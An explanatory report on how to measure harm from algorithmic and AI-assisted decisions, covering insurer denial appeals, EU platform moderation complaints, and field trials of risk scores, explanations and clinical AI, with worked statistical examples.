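The reversals also came late. An initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average, and some patients had to pay part of the cost of the extra hospital days. In the 2019 audit, a patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a scan that the insurer should have approved at once, yet the case appears in appeal records as a success.

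### What is known about algorithms in these denials

None of these totals separates denials that involved an algorithm from denials that didn't. Algorithms probably play a part. *Senate report slams Medicare Advantage insurers for using predictive technology* (Vogel, 2024) describes a Senate report alleging that, from 2019 to 2022, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS used algorithmic tools to sharply increase denials of care after hospital stays.

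The closest thing to a comparison concerns naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary whose managers told staff to follow an algorithm's predicted lengths of stay. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, says that naviHealth also uses an algorithm to decide authorizations. In June 2024, naviHealth handled half of all requests for nursing facilities and denied 14% of those it handled. Insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth denied 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, again more than the others.

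On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's nursing facility denials. The rate for denials naviHealth didn't handle must have been about 92%, if people appealed both kinds equally often. That difference is too small to blame the algorithm for the high reversal rate. The denial rates don't isolate the algorithm's effect either, because naviHealth may have handled different patients, and its staff, training and targets may also differ. To measure that effect, an auditor would need to know which requests the algorithm scored and what it recommended, then review random samples of denials made with and without it.

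Congress is considering a bill that would require insurers to report how many requests they denied with the help of technology such as AI. This count would be useful, but it would not show how many of the denials were wrong.

### Why the 2025 figures aren't comparable

In 2025, insurers reversed 67% of the Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (August 2026). The 2024 figure was 80.7%, but it comes from a different reporting system, so the difference is not evidence of a trend.

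| | 2024 figure | 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Requests covered | All | Only non-urgent ones |
| Insurers covered | All that report to the regulator | The six largest, with 69% of members |
| How KFF combined them | Total reversals divided by total appeals | Average weighted by number of members |
| Share of denials appealed | Known | Not reported |

The weighting alone could account for much of the difference. For example, if one insurer reverses 90% of 9,000 appeals and another with the same number of members reverses 40% of 1,000, the combined reversal rate is 85% when calculated across all appeals but 65% when weighted by members. Something similar probably happened with Kaiser Permanente, which reversed 40% of appeals in 2025. In 2024 people appealed 1.6% of its denials, so it had little influence on that year's total.

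The missing counts also make it impossible to calculate a range for wrong denials in 2025. An insurer can report that 0% of appeals succeeded without saying whether it received any. Percentages without counts can also mislead when comparing insurers. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, yet both issued about 13 denials per 100 members, because Elevance received three times as many requests per member. The regulator has proposed making insurers publish the numbers behind their percentages.

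### Good review or bad first decisions

A high reversal rate can result from careless first decisions, thorough reviewers, or some other reason for the insurer to give in. The 2025 figures suggest the last explanation. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid (the public programme for people with low incomes) and 43% in plans bought on the federal marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, any denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an outside reviewer, and losing there hurts the insurer's public quality rating. The other two markets have no automatic outside medical review.

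KFF suggests that some Medicare Advantage insurers may prefer reversing a denial to risking a loss at the next level of appeal, especially if they expect few people to appeal. If so, the high reversal rate is partly a result of good external oversight, but it is also consistent with a strategy of denying freely and paying those who appeal.

The variation between insurers is just as hard to interpret. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports reversal rates from 14% to 86% for inpatient rehabilitation. The insurer with the 14% rate may make excellent first decisions, or its reviewers may simply approve their colleagues' denials. To find out which, auditors would have to review failed appeals as well as unchallenged denials.

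### Moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users why they removed a post or suspended an account, and to let them contest the decision. Software makes many of these decisions. Users have challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

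Without the right to complain, many of the fifty million reversed decisions would presumably have stood. But the Commission did not say how many decisions users could have challenged, so the error rate is even less certain than for the insurers. If users challenged 2% of decisions, the reversals would be 0.6% of all the decisions they could have challenged. The Commission's figure also doesn't separate automated decisions from human ones.

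A blog analysis by Maynard of the large platforms' official reports puts the reversal rate for challenged decisions at 39.1% for the second half of 2025, with enormous differences between platforms. Maynard calls this the closest thing the law provides to a self-graded error rate, but it covers only the decisions that users challenged.

Users can also take disputes to independent bodies outside the platform. In the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases. Their later results are missing data for a different reason, which is that someone complained but the reviewer never saw the post.

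Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* covers more than 10,000 of the Centre's decisions. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may rule in the user's favor by default.

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned by default, content not seen | 7,378 | 72% |

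The Centre reports that it disagreed with platforms in 1,714 (59%) of the 2,907 cases in which it saw the content. Counting the defaults as disagreements too would give 88%. Neither figure is the reversal rate for all disputes, which would have been between 17% and 88% if the Centre had been able to examine the content in every case.

The cases the Centre examined were also unusual. Users who wanted a suspended account back brought 44% of eligible disputes, but the Centre received the content in fewer than 150 of these cases. It overturned 35% of those suspensions, compared with 52% of decisions to remove a post and 63% of decisions to leave one up. Weighting these rates by the number of disputes of each type gives an overall reversal rate of about 49% instead of 59%. This estimate still assumes that the few suspensions the Centre could examine were typical.

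Another body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report this figure along with a reason to discount it. In cases about restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, 66% of decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those went to the user. Where User Rights carried out a full legal review, the platform's assessment failed 72.1% of the time. (Eder and Russo work for User Rights, though they are open about these problems.)

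Users who won their disputes often saw no change, because the bodies' decisions are not binding. At User Rights, complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7% of cases against Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on hate speech disputes from three civil society groups and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. The reversal rate doesn't measure whether the platform acted, which is the outcome that matters to people still locked out of an account or still reading abuse about themselves.

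### When complaints stopped working

For *Rights without reach* (2025), HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing abuse online, reported 301 posts and comments that lawyers had judged very likely to be illegal. It then filed 134 internal complaints against platforms' decisions to leave content up. The success rate of such complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025.

| Platform | Complaints that succeeded, 2024 | Complaints that succeeded, 2025 |
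|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 37.5% | 6% |
| Instagram | 33% | 0% |
| TikTok | 19% | 0% |
| X | 18% | 21% |

HateAid picked the cases itself and says they are not representative. There were so few complaints that a handful of decisions could change any platform's figure substantially. The 7.2% also isn't comparable to the Commission's 30%, which concerns users who wanted a platform to undo a restriction on their own posts or accounts, whereas HateAid asked platforms to remove what other people had written.

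The test is still valuable because HateAid's choice of cases resembles planting errors to see whether an overseer catches them. If the lawyers were right, every complaint should have succeeded, so the success rate measures the share of wrong decisions that the complaint system corrected. The 7.2% reversal rate therefore means that the review failed, whereas with cases chosen differently it might have suggested that the first decisions were nearly all correct.

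Facebook answered complaints faster in 2025 than in 2024, but they succeeded less often. In 2024 it took more than a week to answer half of them. In 2025 it answered 94% within three days and rejected almost all of them. The law forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone, but HateAid suspects that some do. TikTok answered 76% of its 2024 complaints exactly 30 minutes after receiving them. In January 2026, Arimont, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how it enforces this ban (*Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026).

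### Who doesn't appeal

Some people don't appeal because they accept the decision. Much of the evidence about the rest concerns the obstacles they face. On Facebook, HateAid needed 5 clicks to report a threat as a breach of the platform's rules, but at least 15 to report it as illegal, the route that gives users rights under the Act. YouTube makes people swear "under penalty of perjury" that their report is accurate, and doesn't accept internal complaints about comments. In a user test that HateAid cites, people abandoned 27% of the reports they began through the channel for illegal content, often because they felt overwhelmed by the choices or didn't know how to continue.

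Expertise helps people challenge decisions. In Slovakia, platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content that expert organisations flagged through special channels, according to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. When ordinary users reported illegal content on Facebook, the median time to an assessment was 41 days. Records in which organisations bring many of the cases, such as those of Appeals Centre Europe, may therefore be a poor guide to how someone complaining alone would fare.

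A patient denied care can appeal, pay for the treatment or go without. People who need a nursing facility are often too ill to appeal themselves and depend on a relative or doctor who has the time. The amount of money at stake also seems to affect whether people appeal. They appealed 36% of denials for long-term care hospitals, where Medicare pays about $43,000 per stay, but only 18% of denials for nursing facilities, where it pays about $16,000. Hospitals may help more with expensive cases, or patients may have more to lose.

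Appeals can also take longer than a patient can reasonably wait. Ross and Herman, who investigated Medicare Advantage for STAT, describe a woman with her arm in a sling who could not dress herself or push a walker without help. It took more than a year for a federal judge to rule that her insurer owed her thousands of dollars for over three weeks of treatment, and by then she had spent her life savings.

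None of these obstacles depends on whether the decision was wrong, so many people who never appeal probably have good cases. Because the obstacles don't affect everyone equally, an audit should report its results separately for groups that are likely to have trouble appealing, such as nursing home residents. Insurers denied 40% of residents' requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% for other members.

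An organisation could improve its appeal records by training a model to predict who would appeal and approving those people's requests at the start. It would then receive fewer appeals and reverse fewer decisions, but everyone it expected not to appeal would be worse off.

### Whether better reasons lead to better appeals

Explanations ought to help here by showing people whether they have a case. Eder and colleagues make this argument about the reasons dispute bodies give. A convincing decision in a user's favour might encourage them to go to court, and a convincing decision against them might save them the cost of a hopeless lawsuit. They did not test whether users respond this way.

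A test would have to measure more than the reversal rate, because that rate can move in the wrong direction. As in the invented audit above, this example has 1,000 denials, of which 199 are wrong. It assumes that reviewers reverse every wrong denial that is appealed and no others. With the current letter, people appeal 93 wrong denials and 22 right ones. The other two rows show possible results of a new letter.

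| Letter | Appeals against wrong denials | Appeals against right denials | Reversal rate | Share of wrong denials corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 93 | 22 | 81% | 47% |
| New letter that puts off people with weak cases | 93 | 10 | 90% | 47% |
| New letter that encourages everyone | 150 | 60 | 71% | 75% |

An insurer that chose its letter by reversal rate would pick the second, which raises the rate and spares 12 people a pointless appeal but corrects no additional mistakes. The third letter lowers the rate, although it corrects 57 more wrong denials, because it also leads to 38 more failed appeals.

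Only the last column measures harm, and its denominator has to come from an audit. An insurer could test a new letter on a random half of the people it denies, as with the bank's notices, but compare reversals instead of challenges. Independent reviewers should then examine a sample of those reversals without knowing which letter each person received. Otherwise, a letter that led people to submit more paperwork, or made the insurer more eager to avoid outside review, could appear to have helped people find mistakes.

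## Field studies: overrides and what happened to people

Some researchers have studied AI advice in working organisations and measured what happened to the people affected. In the main studies of this kind, staff saw a score with no explanation. Other researchers have tested explanations on professionals, but with past cases or test images, so nobody's treatment depended on the answers. The evidence about harm and about explanations therefore comes from separate studies.

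### Call screeners and a faulty risk score

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool for the staff who answer its child welfare hotline. It uses administrative records to predict how likely a child is to enter foster care or be the subject of another report, and shows a score from 1 to 20. Staff use the score and the details of the call to decide whether to send an investigator. When the score for foster care risk was 18 or more, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

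Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes miscalculated its inputs and showed a score that was too high or too low. Researchers could not ethically have introduced these errors on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to see whether staff noticed wrong scores.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They also caught some scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

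This is good evidence that staff did not follow the tool blindly. It is weaker evidence that they caught its mistakes. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the score the tool should have shown, and that score is also only a prediction. Some families with an inflated score may have needed a visit because of what the caller said. Most of the errors were small, and the study did not measure whether children came to less harm.

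The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing staff the inputs might have helped them discover the fault. It might also have discouraged them from opening the original records, which they could still consult. This study can't show which effect would have been larger.

### When results are visible only for some people

Investigators learn about a family only if staff send them out. Similarly, a bank sees repayment only on the loans it makes, and a court sees behavior after release only for the people it releases. The decision determines whose results anyone can observe, which researchers call the *selective labels problem*.

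The problem can make a harmful change look good. If explanations make loan officers more cautious, the default rate among approved loans may fall simply because officers refuse more people, including many who would have repaid.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that random assignment solves part of the problem. For example, a bank could show officers an explanation for a random half of 2,000 applications.

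| Per 1,000 applications | Score only | Score and explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 700 | 720 | +20 |
| Loans repaid | 630 | 655 | +25 |
| Defaults | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| Wrongful refusals | Unknown | Unknown | −25 |

Because of the random assignment, both halves contain about the same number of people who would repay a loan. Each of those people either gets a loan and repays it or receives a wrongful refusal. If 25 more of them repaid, 25 fewer received a wrongful refusal. The bank still can't tell whether wrongful refusals fell from 100 to 75 or from 200 to 175, but it doesn't need to know this to judge the explanation. If a wrongful refusal is $\ell$ times as bad as a default, then

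$$\text{change in loss} = \text{change in defaults} - \ell \times \text{change in loans repaid}$$

In the example this is $-5 - 25\ell$, so the explanation reduces harm whatever the weight. (The version that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in 2025 has a sign reversed in one line of the derivation, but its final formula is correct.)

The method assumes that the AI's advice affects the result only through the decision. This assumption would fail at the bank if officers who saw explanations approved the same people for smaller loans, which are easier to repay. It would also be doubtful for letters to applicants, who might manage their money differently after reading one. So the method suits explanations for staff better than explanations for the people being decided about.

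The method also assumes that one case doesn't influence the next. An officer who learns something from an explanation may apply it to later applications that come without one, which would make explanations look less useful than they are.

### Pretrial release in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues developed this method for a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest there, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides whether to release the person on a *signature bond*, which requires no payment, or to set cash bail. A risk assessment tool uses the person's age, criminal history and current charge to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

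From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the researchers made the tool available in a random half of hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first paper on the trial, calls it the first field experiment of its kind. The researchers provided or withheld the scores and recommendation together, so the trial tested the AI's advice and not an explanation of it.

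Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 early cases. Decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 70% of cases when the commissioner couldn't see it and in 75% when the commissioner could. The share of people who had to post cash bail was about 25% in both groups. The tool didn't significantly change how often decisions were wrong, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

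They also estimated how the tool would have done without a commissioner. They could estimate only a range, because nobody knows what would have happened to people whom the tool would have released but the commissioner did not. Even at the end of the range most favourable to the tool, it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner. When the outcome is violent crime, the commissioner does better than the tool if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63. Below these thresholds, the data don't show which does better.

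*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results after two more years of follow-up. The tool clearly changed some decisions. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the tool was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in the group with the tool committed new crimes, compared with 27% in the group without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly between the groups either.

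Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people very well, and bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision.

If that is right, even a perfect explanation could have prevented little crime, and a decision can count as correct without reducing harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the person would have offended on a signature bond, even if the person would also have offended on cash bail and the decision therefore prevented nothing. They acknowledge that their measure ignores what happens under cash bail, and say that including it would require stronger assumptions.

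The small effect is not unusual. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on AI in criminal courts and concludes that AI has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Injuries to children in Colorado

The strongest evidence that AI advice can reduce harm in public services comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could see a risk score for a random half of households. As in Allegheny County, the score ran from 1 to 20. Staff knew what information it used but got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low.

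Grimon and Mills linked the county's files to hospital records from the whole state. The table shows the results in their February 2026 version.

| Hospital visits for | Average per child without score | Change with score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority care | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergencies | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
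| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

Visits of all six kinds fell, but none of the individual changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. An index that combines all six fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not this way of combining them. Counting visits that fall into any of the six categories gives a weaker result (p = 0.100). But children whose scores were temporarily unavailable had outcomes similar to the control group's, as expected if the score caused the improvement. A real reduction in harm seems likely, but the result needs replication.

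The improvement came from investigating more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who didn't. Teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores, so the improvement did not come from doing what the score suggested. Meeting notes suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed.

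Agreement with an AI can mislead in both directions as a surrogate for harm. Measured only by how closely decisions followed its score, the Colorado tool would have appeared to do nothing. In Dane County, decisions moved towards the tool's advice, which would have suggested success, but nothing improved for the people affected.

Harm fell most among Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children, but the reduction in the gaps between groups is not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported it as significant because of a problem with the statistical software. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the results for them are especially uncertain.

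It is unclear whether an explanation would have helped these teams. The score relied mostly on past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. An explanation might have shown staff what the score left out or drawn their attention back to the family's past. A trial could test this by showing staff the score for every household and explaining it for a random half. Grimon and Mills think simpler tools may sometimes work better than elaborate ones because staff have limited time and attention.

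### Explanations tested on fraud analysts

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of explanations from the effect of advice. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed past transactions from an online retailer, with 500 transactions in each condition. They could approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

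The researchers weighted errors by their cost to the retailer. Approving a fraudulent purchase of $100 counted as a loss of $300, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a genuine $100 purchase counted as a loss of only $80, because the customer might find another way to pay. The table shows the resulting loss as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in.

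| What analysts saw besides the transaction | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Fraud score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 |
| Score and LIME explanation | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 |
| Score and randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
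| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

The score made analysts faster. The three real explanations slowed them down again without significantly improving their decisions, and did no better than fake explanations. Analysts still felt more confident with most of the real ones. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the largest revenue loss, which shows why the weights matter. However, neither figure differs significantly from the result for the score alone.

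In an earlier study with the same analysts, researchers had concluded that explanations improved accuracy. They had used a sample in which half of the transactions were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those that actually reach the analysts, and had treated all errors as equally costly.

The newer study is more realistic but still small. Only 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, or about 75 per condition, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order and may have become better at ignoring explanations by the time they reached the fake ones.

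### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found a much larger benefit. They asked an entire shift of workers at a Siemens factory to look for defects in 200 images of electronic products. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless product and the AI's quality score. A randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap showing where a defect might be. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with or without a heatmap.

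| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of two rates: the share of faulty items that people catch and the share of good items that they pass. Factory workers with heatmaps improved on both without taking longer. This is one of the clearest cases of explanations helping people both follow good advice and reject bad advice. It fits the theory that explanations help when people can check the answer, since a worker can compare the highlighted spot with the faultless product.

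The radiologists' results are more mixed. Radiologists found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps, so the whole gain came from clear X-rays. Based on the table, the share of clear X-rays they judged correctly rose from about 68% to 77%. In a hospital, that could spare healthy patients unnecessary follow-up. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled the AI's wrong advice less often, so heatmaps could do harm if the AI's mistakes were more serious than the false alarms the heatmaps prevented.

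These participants did tasks close to their normal work, so the results are more relevant than those from online volunteers. But their answers did not affect which products left the factory or which patients received treatment.

### Why outcome trials of explanations are rare

Outcome trials of explanations have to be very large because serious harm is rare. If $p_1$ is the rate of harm without explanations and $p_2$ the rate with them, the number of cases needed in each arm of the trial is about

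$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. A trial needs about 35,000 cases in each arm to detect a fall in serious harm from 1.0% to 0.8% of cases. Collecting those 70,000 cases at the rate children entered the Colorado trial would take about 21 years.

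Grimon and Mills could use far fewer because hospital visits are common and the estimated effects were large. For confirmed maltreatment, the rarest of their six outcomes, the trial was too small to be informative. The effect of explanations is harder to detect because both groups already have the AI's advice, and an explanation can only prevent harm that remains after people have used that advice.

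The required number also grows if the organisation assigns whole staff members to one condition. Decisions by the same officer tend to resemble each other, so 100 cases from one officer contain less information than one case from each of 100 officers. The sample has to increase by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of cases per officer and $\rho$ is the correlation between cases that the same officer handles. With 100 cases each and a correlation of just 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so the trial needs nearly 70,000 cases in each arm. Randomising individual cases instead largely avoids this, but officers may then carry lessons from explained cases over to unexplained ones.

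A trial is easier if it concentrates on cases where harm is common. If serious harm affects 5% of a high-risk group, detecting a one-fifth reduction, to 4%, takes about 6,700 cases per arm. The result would apply only to that group, but the group may include much of the harm that matters.

Field studies also face practical obstacles. The organisation that makes a decision often doesn't hold the records of what happened next. In Colorado, the injuries were recorded in hospital files, not in the child protection agency's system. An organisation may also be unwilling to withhold explanations from half its staff, although introducing them gradually also means that everyone goes without them for a while.

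### Staged rollouts and model updates

In a *staged rollout*, an organisation introduces explanations to different offices at different times, ideally in random order. Researchers can then compare offices that have explanations with offices that don't yet, over the same months. This is more convincing than comparing one office before and after it gets explanations, because a recession or a change in the law affects both groups of offices.

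Allegheny County introduced its tool everywhere at once, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could only compare decisions made before and after its introduction. The share of investigated families for whom the county opened a new case rose from 18% to 21%. The tool may have caused the increase, but other changes over the same period could also have caused it.

Updates to the AI can spoil a study based on a staged rollout. Suppose a bank gives explanations to half its branches in April and to the other half in July, when it also installs a new model in every branch. The new model leads to 40 wrong decisions per 1,000, with or without explanations.

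| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 50 | 50 |
| April to June, explanations in group A only | 45 | 50 |
| July to September, explanations and new model in both | 40 | 40 |

Group B improved by 10 when it received explanations, but the new model caused all of that improvement. Only the comparison between April and June shows the effect of explanations, a reduction of 5, and it applies to a model the bank no longer uses. After July, every branch has explanations, so the bank can't discover that they have stopped helping.

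The simplest solution is to keep the same model until the rollout ends. If that would delay an important improvement, the bank can record the model version for every decision and leave a few randomly chosen branches without explanations after each update. Neither step helps if the supplier sells explanations only as part of a new model, because the bank then always introduces both together.

Frequent model updates are also a problem for ordinary trials. The final results of the Dane County trial came out more than six years after it began, and they were still relevant because the tool used a fixed formula. If a company replaces its model every few months, the results of a trial that long would describe a version it stopped using years earlier.

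### Loss of skill

Some effects take longer to appear than most trials last. People who use an AI every day may lose the ability to do the work without it, which would also make them worse at noticing its mistakes. The call screeners had learned to assess families before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the related concern that screeners who start with the tool may not develop the same skill.

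The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out possible growths. They looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

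Critics are right to be cautious, because nobody assigned examinations at random. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before it. *Augmentation or erosion?* also mentions seasonal variation and other trends as possible explanations. A lasting loss of skill after three months would be surprising, though doctors' attention when the AI is off might decline faster.

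A later prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), did not find the same problem. It covered 5,013 examinations by seven inexperienced and six experienced doctors. The inexperienced doctors' polyp detection rate was 31.9% before they used AI, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% without it afterwards. The difference between the first and last figures was not statistically significant, and the trial found no clear gain or loss of skill in either group. But with only 13 doctors, it can't rule out a modest loss, so the two studies together leave the question open.

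Whether a loss of skill harms patients depends on how often doctors work without AI. If AI raises detection by 3 percentage points when doctors use it, but having used it lowers their detection by 6 points when they work without it, overall detection improves only if they use AI in more than two thirds of examinations. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, one expert said that some people would accept the loss if AI finds more cancer overall, while others would worry that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale without proper supervision.

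Detection is itself a surrogate outcome. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* argues that large studies such as ACCEPT are needed to show whether better detection reduces bowel cancer cases and deaths. That will take years because adenomas grow slowly.

These studies tested an AI that marks suspicious areas, not explanations of its advice. Explanations could preserve skill by teaching people what to look for, or weaken it by doing more of the thinking for them. To find out, a bank could have its officers decide a small random share of applications each month without AI help. If their unaided decisions got worse over a year or two, but more slowly among officers who normally see explanations, the explanations would be slowing the loss of skill, an effect that a short trial could not have measured.
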